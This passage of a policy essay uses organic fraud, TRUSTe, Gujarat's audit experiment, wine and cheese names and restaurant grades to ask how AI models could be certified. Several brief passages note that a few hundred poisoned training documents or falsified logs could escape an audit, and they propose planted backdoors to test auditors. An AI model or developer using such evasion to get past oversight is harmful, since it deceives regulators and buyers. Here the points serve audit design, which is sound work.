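A producer is harder to catch when its papers are genuine but cover only some of what it sells. Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Missouri, had fields with real organic certification. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold at least $142 million of grain, most of it falsely marketed as organic. He pleaded guilty to fraud, and in 2019 a federal court in Iowa sentenced him to just over ten years in prison. Inspecting the certified fields would not have revealed where the other grain came from, but a certifier could have compared his sales with what those fields could grow.

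A certifier could make a similar comparison in AI. The computing needed to train a model depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of data, so the certifier could estimate how much computing the declared data should have required and check that estimate against the developer's bills for chips. A large gap might mean that the developer had also trained on undeclared data. But the comparison would miss a few hundred poisoned documents, and a developer could attribute a moderate gap to failed experiments.

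### Certifiers who earn more by approving

Energy Star's officials seem to have been careless, but a certifier may also have a financial reason to be lenient. TRUSTe, an American company, issued seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about their privacy. It promised to re-examine certified companies every year. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014).

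TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly missed. If a review cost more than that, skipping the reviews would have saved TRUSTe money even after the settlement. The FTC also required TRUSTe to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years, which would make missed reviews there easier to detect.

Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers are unlikely to enforce tough rules when they earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. Suppose 100 developers apply for a certificate, and 70 of them meet the standard. Two certifiers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of the qualified applicants, but one catches 90 per cent of the unqualified ones and the other only 20 per cent.

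| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good models certified | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Bad models certified | 3 | 24 |
| Certificates issued | 69.5 | 90.5 |
| Chance that a certified model complies | 96% | 73% |

The strict certifier's approval greatly raises a buyer's confidence, while the lenient certifier's approval raises it only from 70 to 73 per cent, which is hardly worth paying for. But the lenient certifier issues 30 per cent more certificates, so it earns 30 per cent more if it charges for each one, and it probably spends less on inspections. Buyers see the same kind of certificate from both. If certifiers had to publish how many applicants they reject, buyers could learn something about how strict each one is, although a low number might also mean that the applicants were good.

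The example assumes that both certifiers attract the same applicants, but untrustworthy applicants probably favor the lenient one. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise simply because shops are more likely than hobbyists' pages both to need a seal and to be untrustworthy.

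Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown site with something to hide may gain a lot. If a seal costs 2 and is worth 1 to the famous shop and 5 to the dubious site, only the dubious site will buy it. A strict certifier would reject that site, but a lenient one would take its fee and certify it. In the example above, if only 40 of the lenient certifier's 100 applicants met the standard, it would certify 38 good models and 48 bad ones. A certified model would then have a 44 per cent chance of complying, compared with 70 per cent for developers in general.

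Edelman judged the sites using SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, so a site could have deserved the seal and still been untrustworthy in other ways. But many visitors probably took the seal as a sign that the site was safe, and AI buyers could make the same mistake with a certificate about training data. Seals need not attract the worst applicants. An earlier version of the paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, whose seal was a modestly good sign.

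Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), accused it in *Delve* of producing fake evidence for its clients and of writing the conclusions of auditors who then approved them without proper checks. Delve disputes this and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. An anonymous accusation is not enough to conclude that Delve did anything wrong, but it does suggest a simple check for any certification scheme, which is to compare an auditor's reports on different clients. Templates can explain why two reports have the same headings and standard wording, but not identical findings about companies with different systems.

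### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether certifiers' incentives can be fixed comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. An auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports.

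In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note that the price of the audits alone was suspicious. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably saving money by not taking all the measurements.

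The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of the factories at random to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts.

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
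- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

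Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the old system. The auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers to satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

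Across all the pollutants, the estimates were as follows.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system eliminated about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

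Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system, a unit based on how much readings vary between factories. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think those readings were real.

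The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The regulator's penalties explain this, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear if its pollution was reported honestly. The regulator closed factories, cut off their electricity or threatened to close them in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was no more than one and a half times the limit.

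Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other things might have changed at the same time. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could simply have kept the extra money. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have started to collude with the people checking them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the system cost an extra $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

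### How large a penalty has to be

A company that expects to profit from cheating will be deterred only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose a false certificate would bring an AI developer an extra $10 million in sales, and cheats have a 5 per cent chance of being caught. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million. A penalty the size of TRUSTe's $200,000 would deter only fraud that gains less than $10,000.

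Few start-ups could pay $200 million. A company with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, however large the fine, so its expected loss from cheating is at most $1 million. Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 per cent would reduce the necessary penalty to $20 million, which the company could just about pay. Better detection would therefore deter small developers more than a larger fine would. A certifier could also ask for a deposit. Gujarat's regulator required about 3 per cent of the factories in the study to provide a bank guarantee of their future conduct.

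The same calculation applies to certifiers. If a lenient certifier earns an extra $1 million from certificates it should have refused, and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter it. Losing the right to issue certificates might cost it more than that, if the regulator is willing to revoke that right. Gujarat's regulator already had this power, but it rarely had good evidence of false reports until the back-checks began.

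### Which reforms would work for AI

It would be fairly simple to stop certifiers' pay from depending on their findings. Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and an independent body could choose each developer's certifier and pay it a fixed fee. The fee has to cover the real cost of the work. For example, a certifier's claim to have repeated a tenth of Motif 3's training for $10,000 would not be credible.

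Random assignment needs more adjustment. Measuring a factory's waste water takes about a day, but an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's code and records. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields could stay with a client for several years before moving on. Qualified AI auditors may be few, and some may work for competitors to whom the developer would not want to show its training data. The independent body would have to exclude auditors with such conflicts and choose at random from those left, possibly only two or three.

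Back-checks would work well for anything a second auditor can measure again. A second team could rerun the safety tests on the same weights, or use fingerprinting to check the list of base models. But it could check the training itself only by examining the same logs and checkpoints as the first team, and if the developer had falsified them before the first audit, both teams might be fooled.

A bonus for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat the auditors and the colleges measured the same chemicals with the same equipment, so agreement was a good sign that both were right. If two AI auditors judge whether a developer's safety work was "adequate", paying them to agree would encourage each to give the answer it expects from the other.

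It would be better to reward auditors for finding errors the regulator has planted. A cooperative developer could submit a training record with a missing dataset, or a small model with a known backdoor, and the regulator could see which auditors noticed. GAO's petrol-powered alarm clock was such a test. These tests would only show whether auditors catch tricks the regulator has thought of, so the regulator would need to invent new ones regularly.

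These reforms depend on developers being unable to choose another certifier. Gujarat required its audits by law and could close a factory that failed to submit one, yet more than a quarter of the factories in the experiment submitted no report in the first year. Some of those factories had closed or said the rules did not cover them. AI certification is mostly voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could buy a certificate from a more lenient organisation, unless governments or large customers agreed to accept only certificates from the common scheme.

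## Do labels raise quality, or only prices?

Even an accurate certificate makes AI safer only if it changes what buyers choose or what developers build. Economists have measured what people pay for food with a protected name, and health officials have tried posting hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Some of these labels clearly raised prices. Fewer studies have measured quality, and other researchers have since overturned their most famous result.

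### Why a shared name can fail

A grower whose apples taste better earns nothing extra if shoppers can't tell them from ordinary ones. A protected name can solve this if growers must meet a quality standard to use it. Moschini, Menapace and Pick (2008), in *Geographical Indications and the Competitive Provision of Quality in Agricultural Markets*, modelled a market in which any farmer can pay for certification and use the name. In their model, the name leads farmers to produce more high-quality food, though still less than would be ideal. Consumers gain most, because competition between certified farmers holds prices down. Producers may also gain if they own something scarce, such as land suited to the crop.

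*Quality certification by geographical indications, trademarks and firm reputation* (Menapace and Moschini, 2012) also accounts for the reputations of individual firms. A firm has to pay for quality before buyers notice it, so it needs higher prices later to recover the cost. Certification makes that cost easier to recover in the paper's model, which assumes that one region has a way of producing quality that other regions lack. AI has no obvious equivalent, since developers with enough money, chips and staff can use the same training methods anywhere. The paper therefore gives little support to certifying where an AI model was trained.

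Producers who share a name are also tempted to live off each other's reputation. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, studied a group of identical firms whose customers know the group's average quality but can't trace a product to the firm that made it. Each firm stops improving its product at the point where

price gain from a better group reputation = (1 + r × N ÷ s) × cost of the improvement.

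N is the number of firms, r is the rate at which they discount future income, and s is the speed at which buyers learn about quality. If r is 0.05 and s is 0.5, the bracket equals 1.1 for a single firm, which therefore makes almost every improvement that pays for itself. For 100 firms the bracket equals 11, so each firm improves its product only if the same improvement by the whole group would raise the price by at least 11 times what the improvement costs.

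Winfree and McCluskey's remedy is a minimum standard for everyone who uses the name, but the standard has to measure what buyers care about. The grading system for Washington apples rewarded colour, shape and size and gave little weight to taste, although growers could have tested sweetness and firmness without damaging the fruit. By the time of the study, the industry was worried that its Red Delicious apples no longer tasted good. A certificate that rewarded AI developers for thorough paperwork could similarly fail to make their models safer.

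AI buyers usually know which company made a model, so a large developer can't hide poor quality behind a shared certificate as easily as an apple grower can. Free-riding is more likely among the many small companies that adapt open models. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches still tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. In the model in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016), however, a shared name can strengthen the incentive to invest when the group starts with a poor reputation and its main problem is quality control.

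### What buyers pay for a protected name

The EU's intellectual property office found that products with a geographical indication (GI) sold for more than twice as much as similar products without one. Most of that gap may reflect other differences between the products. *A Meta-Analysis of Geographical Indication Food Valuation Studies* (Deselnicu, Costanigro and colleagues, 2013) combined 134 estimates from 22 papers, many of which adjusted for such differences, and found an average premium of 15 per cent. Premiums varied widely between products. The Italian cheese Valle d'Aosta Fromadzo sold for 182 per cent more than its unlabelled rivals, while Provolone Valpadana sold for 37 per cent less.

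Deselnicu and colleagues then estimated how the premium for other products differs from the premium for coffee, holding constant the kind of label and each study's method.

| Product | Premium compared with coffee's |
|---|---|
| Grain | 122 points higher |
| Meat | 72 points higher |
| Fruit and vegetables | 64 points higher |
| Cheese | 43 points higher |
| Olive oil | 31 points higher |
| Wine | 22 points higher |

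The ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the premiums, since only about five of the estimates were for grain and four for coffee. Names of origin earned the largest premiums on simple products from many small farmers, and smaller ones on wine and olive oil, which usually also carry a producer's brand. Deselnicu and colleagues suggest that brands and names of origin can substitute for each other, so a buyer who already trusts the brand pays less for the name. If the same is true of AI, a certificate will be worth more to an unknown start-up than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

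Strict rules seem to raise the premium, though not consistently. Of the EU's two main food labels, a protected designation of origin (PDO) requires every stage of production to take place in the named area, while a protected geographical indication (PGI) requires only some of it to. A PDO added about 21 percentage points to the premium of a regional name with no legal rules, or about 9 points in the European studies alone. The estimates for PGI products were too imprecise to be useful. American trademarks of origin added 39 points, even though their rules are generally looser than those for a PDO.

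One explanation is that American and European shoppers differ in ways the model could not capture. Deselnicu and colleagues also suggest that, with two labels of different strictness, a good producer can show its quality sooner and needs a smaller premium to repay the cost of building a reputation. If so, a high premium may mean that buyers find quality hard to recognise, so a government shouldn't judge an AI certificate by how much it lets developers charge.

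The premium has to cover the cost of inspections and of following the rules, and a supermarket may keep the rest, so the producer may earn no extra profit.

### Champagne before the rules on grapes

French wine offers a way to separate the effect of a name from the effect of better production. In the early twentieth century, merchants were selling wine from other parts of France as Champagne or Bordeaux. The government responded by limiting each name to wine from a defined area, starting with a first Champagne zone in 1908, then Bordeaux and a second Champagne zone in 1911. At first the rules covered only where the grapes grew. France did not restrict the type of grape until 1927 or set maximum yields until 1935.

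In *The Value of Terroir: A Historical Analysis of the Bordeaux and Champagne Geographical Indications*, Haeck, Meloni and Swinnen (2019) report that protection greatly raised the price of some Champagne but had no significant effect on Bordeaux or on other Champagne. Their 2018 conference paper gives the details. They collected yearly prices for 81 wine-producing departments, the French administrative districts, and calculated

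effect of the name = price change where the name was protected − price change elsewhere.

Wine from the first Champagne zone cost on average 72 per cent more than wine from unprotected departments before protection, and 326 per cent more afterwards. Bordeaux's premium fell from 21 per cent to 4 per cent. Harvests per hectare had fallen in the protected areas, which could have raised prices by itself, but the estimated price effect for the first Champagne zone remained large after the researchers adjusted for this.

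Buyers therefore paid much more for Champagne before the law required anybody to improve it. They may still have benefited, because a bottle labelled Champagne was now less likely to be an imitation. Growers may also have improved their wine voluntarily, but we can't tell from prices alone. Much of the long-run gain has gone to landowners. By 2014 a hectare of vineyard entitled to the Champagne name was worth about €1 million on average, compared with €13,000 for land just outside the boundary.

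Bordeaux's protected area covered about 140,000 hectares, roughly nine times as much as Champagne's, and included both famous estates and former marshland that produced poor wine. Drinkers could learn little about a wine's quality from the name. Certifying that a model is American would have the same weakness, because American models differ so much in how easily an attacker can hijack them.

Production rules can also lower quality. The 1967 rules for Chianti required producers to add a large share of white grapes, which made the wine unsuitable for ageing. In the 1970s a few Tuscan families ignored the rules and had to sell their wine in the lowest official category. These "Super Tuscans" became so admired and expensive that the authorities later changed the rules to admit them. AI training methods change much faster than winemaking, so a process certificate that prescribed today's methods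 could soon penalise a developer for using a safer one.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Food poisoning is a closer analogy to AI safety than the taste of wine is, because diners can't see the kitchen and a mistake can put them in hospital. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter-grade card after each hygiene inspection, and many had to display it in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

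Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results to the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and found that grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies public disclosure, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003. Restaurants may have earned these better results by cleaning up, which they now had a financial reason to do, but inspectors might also have become more generous because a bad grade now cost the owner money.

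Jin and Leslie addressed this using hospital records. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20 per cent, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 places around the world that adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. In 61 per cent of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the finding on illness.

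Ho and colleagues found the same fall when they used the original years, 1995 to 1999. They then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked in 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from that peak when the grades were introduced, and they were falling in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues therefore ran the original analysis on those counties as if they had also introduced grades. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) reports a later version of this test. Converted from logarithms, the estimated changes in food-related admissions are as follows.

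| Method | Los Angeles, with compulsory grades | Rest of Southern California, no change in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −27% | −27% |
| Model that lets food-related illness follow its own trend | −18% | −19% |
| The same, using only admissions within the region | +11% | +9% |

The two increases in the bottom row are too small to distinguish from chance. Whichever method the researchers used, the apparent benefit of the grades was just as large in counties that had not introduced them.

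In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that Los Angeles did not improve significantly more than the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the fall appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, especially since investigators traced much of it to eggs from one large ranch and California then tightened its rules for egg producers.

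The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues note in their working paper that better methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They had the same problem when designing a randomised trial of grading around Seattle, where even a 20 per cent fall would have been hard to detect. In New York City, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began. That is encouraging, but it assumes that the rest of the state is a fair comparison, and the same assumption failed in California.

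Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other results, and nobody has overturned them. Diners probably did notice the grades, and restaurants probably responded by earning better ones. An AI certificate might likewise lead developers to earn better scores. Finding out whether it also reduced harm would be harder than for restaurants, because the gravest AI harms are much rarer than food poisoning and hospitals don't keep records of them.

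### A management certificate that may have cut pollution

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. A certified company must have an environmental policy, set goals, keep records and let an outside auditor check its system. The standard doesn't limit how much the company may pollute. It therefore resembles a process certificate that requires an AI developer to have a safety procedure but sets no minimum level of safety for the model.

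*Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, tested whether such a standard produces more than paperwork, using data on more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did. The difference remained after the study adjusted for each facility's earlier emissions and its record of obeying the law.

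Facilities chose whether to seek certification, and those already planning to cut pollution may have been the most likely to apply. Potoski and Prakash used statistical methods to correct for this, but such corrections are less convincing than assigning factories at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did. All the facilities also faced inspections and penalties under the Clean Air Act. A management system may help a company meet limits the law already sets, but most AI developers face no comparable limit on how dangerous their models can be.

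### How buyers respond to origin

Labels of national origin have a weaker record than hygiene grades. In 2009 the United States began requiring shops to state where fresh beef, pork and some other meats came from, a rule that later led to a trade dispute. Mykel Taylor and Glynn Tonsor examined grocery sales in *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States* (2013) and found no sign that the labels had changed demand, even though Americans regularly tell researchers that they want this information. Many shoppers probably never noticed the labels. And most of the beef in American shops was already American, so the labels rarely gave anyone a reason to switch.

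AI buyers have more varied options, and many choose Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese in October 2026. OpenRouter lists each model under its developer's name, so a place certificate would add little to what these customers could already easily find out.

The ranking counts tokens, which makes cheap models look more important than they would in a ranking by spending, because a dollar buys more of their tokens. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to switch models to save money. A bank or hospital that contracts directly with an American developer wouldn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

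Origin seems to matter to companies when the public is watching. When Reuters asked Airbnb about its Chinese models, the company stressed that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". But Cursor's experience suggests that the damage from disclosure can be limited. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company about five months after the public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. AsiaOne reports that even an American federal website used a model from Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

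Experiments with safety labels for AI have had mixed results. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) and found that a label increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among participants who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Both studies measured what people said about imagined or simulated systems. The example of meat labels suggests that people might show less interest in labels when they actually buy something.

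A label that increases trust can cause harm if it leads users to check a model's work less carefully. Suppose a model makes two dangerous mistakes in every 1,000 tasks and users catch half of them, so one gets through. If users trust a certificate and start catching only a quarter, 1.5 get through. The developer would then have to cut the model's mistakes by a third to bring harm back to its original level. Restaurant grades carry less of this risk because diners had no way to check the kitchen before grades existed.

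### Who would pay for other people's safety

A diner who chooses a clean restaurant protects themselves, but a company that buys a safer AI model may mostly protect other people, such as those a criminal would have defrauded using a less safe model. Suppose a certified model costs a company an extra $30,000 a year and reduces the expected harm by $50,000, of which $10,000 would have fallen on the company and the rest on other people. Society would gain $20,000 from the purchase, but the company would lose $20,000, so it would buy the cheaper model.

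Some people will pay to help strangers. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American supermarkets for *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015). The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular bulk coffees by almost 10 per cent compared with a plain label. When the researchers raised the price of the more expensive labelled coffee by 8 per cent, it sold about as well as before, but a 9 per cent rise cut sales of the cheaper one by 30 per cent. Companies that choose AI models by cost per token probably resemble buyers of the cheaper coffee.

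Liability could make the certified model worth buying. If courts made the company in the example pay for half the harm to others, the certified model would save it $10,000 + $20,000 = $30,000, exactly the model's extra cost. With full liability, the model would save the company $50,000, so the company would buy it.

Insurers could then include that liability in the company's annual premium. If certified customers cost an insurer $40,000 less in claims, it can offer them up to $40,000 off the premium. The insurer also has a reason to check whether the certificate is any good, because the insurer pays when a certified model causes harm. Fire insurers had the same interest in the 1890s, when they supported the electrical testing in Chicago that grew into Underwriters Laboratories. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, now combines a standard for AI agents with audits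 and insurance.

An insurer needs a record of claims to set a discount for certified models, and the record for AI is short. Insurers can also refuse to cover harm from AI, in which case a company gets no discount for using a certified model. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording, drafted by the data company Verisk, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

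Insurers have little reason to reward certificates that prevent the largest disasters, because policies cap what they pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million expects to pay only $100 a year for this risk, so it would take at most $100 off the annual premium for a certificate that eliminated it.

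A government can act for the people who would be harmed, both as a regulator and as a large customer. It could refuse to buy software unless the seller names the exact model inside and has certified safety tests for it. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied a similar policy in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). After some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction, private developers in those cities also adopted it more often, partly because local architects and builders had learned how to meet it.

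That kind of spread is plausible for AI because once a developer has trained a safer model for a government contract, it can sell the same model to everyone at almost no extra cost. But some safeguards annoy customers or require more computing power, and the developer could switch those off in the version it sells to others.

Purchasing rules have less influence over free models. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines pays Alibaba nothing, so Alibaba can't charge it more for a safer version. Alibaba's paying customers, or the companies that adapt Qwen and sell the result, would have to cover the cost of certification.

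## Who writes the rules, and who gains from them

Once governments or large customers insist on certificates, whoever writes the standard decides which developers can sell to them. The fifth premise of the case for certification is that established firms do not write the rules for their own benefit. For centuries, wine and cheese producers have accused each other of writing rules that way, using the same three tools: where the region's boundary runs, what the specification requires and how much it costs to comply.

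### What counts as capture

Capture happens when the firms that profit from a scheme's rules also control them. AI developers know things about training that officials don't, so a standard-setter should consult them. This is ordinary expert influence as long as the standard-setter can check the advice and reject it. It becomes capture when the firms can push through or block a rule without persuading anyone who doesn't share their interest.

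Capture means that companies control the rules they are supposed to follow, whereas protectionism favours domestic companies over foreign ones. Suppose two large American developers dominate the committee that writes an American standard and add a requirement that only companies of their size can afford. If the losers are American start-ups, the developers have captured the scheme, but it isn't protectionist. A minister who bans foreign models against the wishes of the domestic companies that use them is being protectionist without having been captured by anyone.

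*The political economy of geographical indications*, by Deconinck, Swinnen and Meloni, describes an early case that looks like regulatory capture. After 1688, British tariffs on French wine made port and Chianti popular in Britain, and growers outside the original areas started producing them. The original growers asked for rules to keep the newcomers out, and rulers granted them in Chianti in 1716 and in Porto in 1756. Those rulers apparently owned vineyards inside the new boundaries. Chianti's boundary then stayed the same for more than 200 years.

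### Where to draw the boundary

Deconinck and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how large an area different groups would want. Producers inside the area share fixed costs F, such as marketing, and each also pays c to certify its own output. If there are q producers and each sells one unit,

profit per producer = price − c − F ÷ q.

Admitting more producers reduces each one's share of the fixed costs. It also lowers the price, because supply rises and buyers may think less of a name that covers a larger area. Suppose the price is 100 − q, c is 10 and F is 900.

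| Producers | Price | Cost per producer | Profit per producer | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 900 |
| 45 | 55 | 30 | 25 | 1,125 |
| 78 | 22 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 36 |

Existing members do best with 30 producers. Producers as a whole would do best with 45, but the first 30 would each lose 5 by letting the others in. If anyone could join, producers would keep joining until there were 78 and almost no profit was left. In the model, insiders always want a smaller area than is best for all producers together, and open access always leads to a larger one.

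The best area for society could be any of these sizes, or none of them. If the newcomers' wine is just as good, even open access admits too few producers, because drinkers gain from lower prices. If quality falls steeply away from the centre, the best area may be smaller than the insiders want. A narrow boundary therefore doesn't prove capture, and lobbying by outsiders can make an area too large. *The Size of Terroir* (Deconinck and Swinnen, 2021) gives a more general framework for how an area's size affects each group's reasons to lobby.

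Until 2009, Prosecco was the name of a grape traditionally grown in a small area of hills around Conegliano and Valdobbiadene in north-eastern Italy. Growers elsewhere could plant the grape and put its name on their bottles. To protect the name as a geographical indication (GI), Italy had to tie it to a place, so it extended Prosecco's boundary to include a village of that name near Trieste. The village is almost 150 kilometres from the hills, according to BKWine's *Did the Italians hijack the grape name prosecco*.

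In July 2009 Italy created a protected area big enough to include both, and renamed the grape Glera. From 1 August, producers outside the area's nine provinces had to write Glera on their labels, according to Drinks International's *Italy*. The growers in the hills received their own, higher classification. *Spreading the gains from geographical indications*, a 2024 study of the extension, found that established producers and newcomers clashed over what Prosecco should be. It credits political leadership, the design of the governing bodies and a range of names for different territories with keeping the conflict under control.

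The new area had 36,130 hectares of vineyards by 2021 and exported 81 per cent of its wine in 2023, according to Italian Wine Central's *Prosecco DOC*. Growers of the same grape elsewhere, including in Australia, lost out. Davison, Henckels and colleagues (2023), in *The European Union's Attempts to Limit the Use of the Term 'Prosecco'*, cite reports from the time suggesting that Italy renamed the grape to remove an obstacle to protecting the name. They were not paid for the paper, but wrote it at the request of the Australian wine industry.

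According to the official description of the wine, hosted on gob.mx, documents from the late seventeenth century already mention a fine white Prosecco from around the village. That history supports a link to Trieste, but it doesn't explain why the area runs almost to Verona. The boundary makes more sense as a map of where Italians were already making Prosecco. These producers clearly gained from the rule, but it is less clear that they controlled it, since the Italian government had its own reasons to want more exports.

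For an AI model, the boundary would be a definition of where a company "developed" it. A US government contract clause on "American AI" needs such a definition, as did South Korea's rule that its national model be built "from scratch". Three possible definitions would treat three developers as follows, assuming the large American developer does all its training in the United States.

| A model is American if | Large US developer | Cursor's Composer 2 | French developer that pre-trains on rented US chips |
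|---|---|---|---|
| An American company made it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its pre-training took place in the US | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both are true | Yes | No | No |

The large developer qualifies under every definition, so it can argue for the strictest one without disqualifying itself. That definition would exclude an American competitor as well as a French one.

AI developers may also have less reason than winegrowers to let newcomers in. In the wine model, insiders accept new members only because they help pay the fixed costs. Without those costs, insiders would always want a smaller area. AI developers would mostly pay for their own audits, so a new certificate holder would bring them more competition and save them very little.

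### What the specification requires

The dispute over Camembert de Normandie concerns how producers make the cheese, and the main opponents are all French. Camembert de Normandie is a protected designation of origin (PDO) that requires raw milk. Larger companies such as Lactalis also make camembert in Normandy, often from pasteurised milk, and used to label it "fabriqué en Normandie" (made in Normandy). Such cheese accounts for 70 per cent of the region's camembert, according to Questel's parliamentary question *Référence à la Normandie sur les camemberts non-AOP*, which puts the industrial producers' case.

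Changing the PDO's specification was one way to end the dispute, but the French Ministry of Agriculture records that the request to do so was withdrawn in July 2020. Later that month the consumer-protection authority announced that "made in Normandy" labels undermined the protected name. Lactalis, the Isigny Sainte-Mère cooperative and a union of camembert makers asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement. INAO, the agency in charge of protected names, reports that the court rejected all three appeals in July 2022. The court has since ruled on particular packages. The Connexion reports that Lactalis had to remove "fabriqué en Normandie" from its Lanquetot cheese but could keep the Norman coat of arms.

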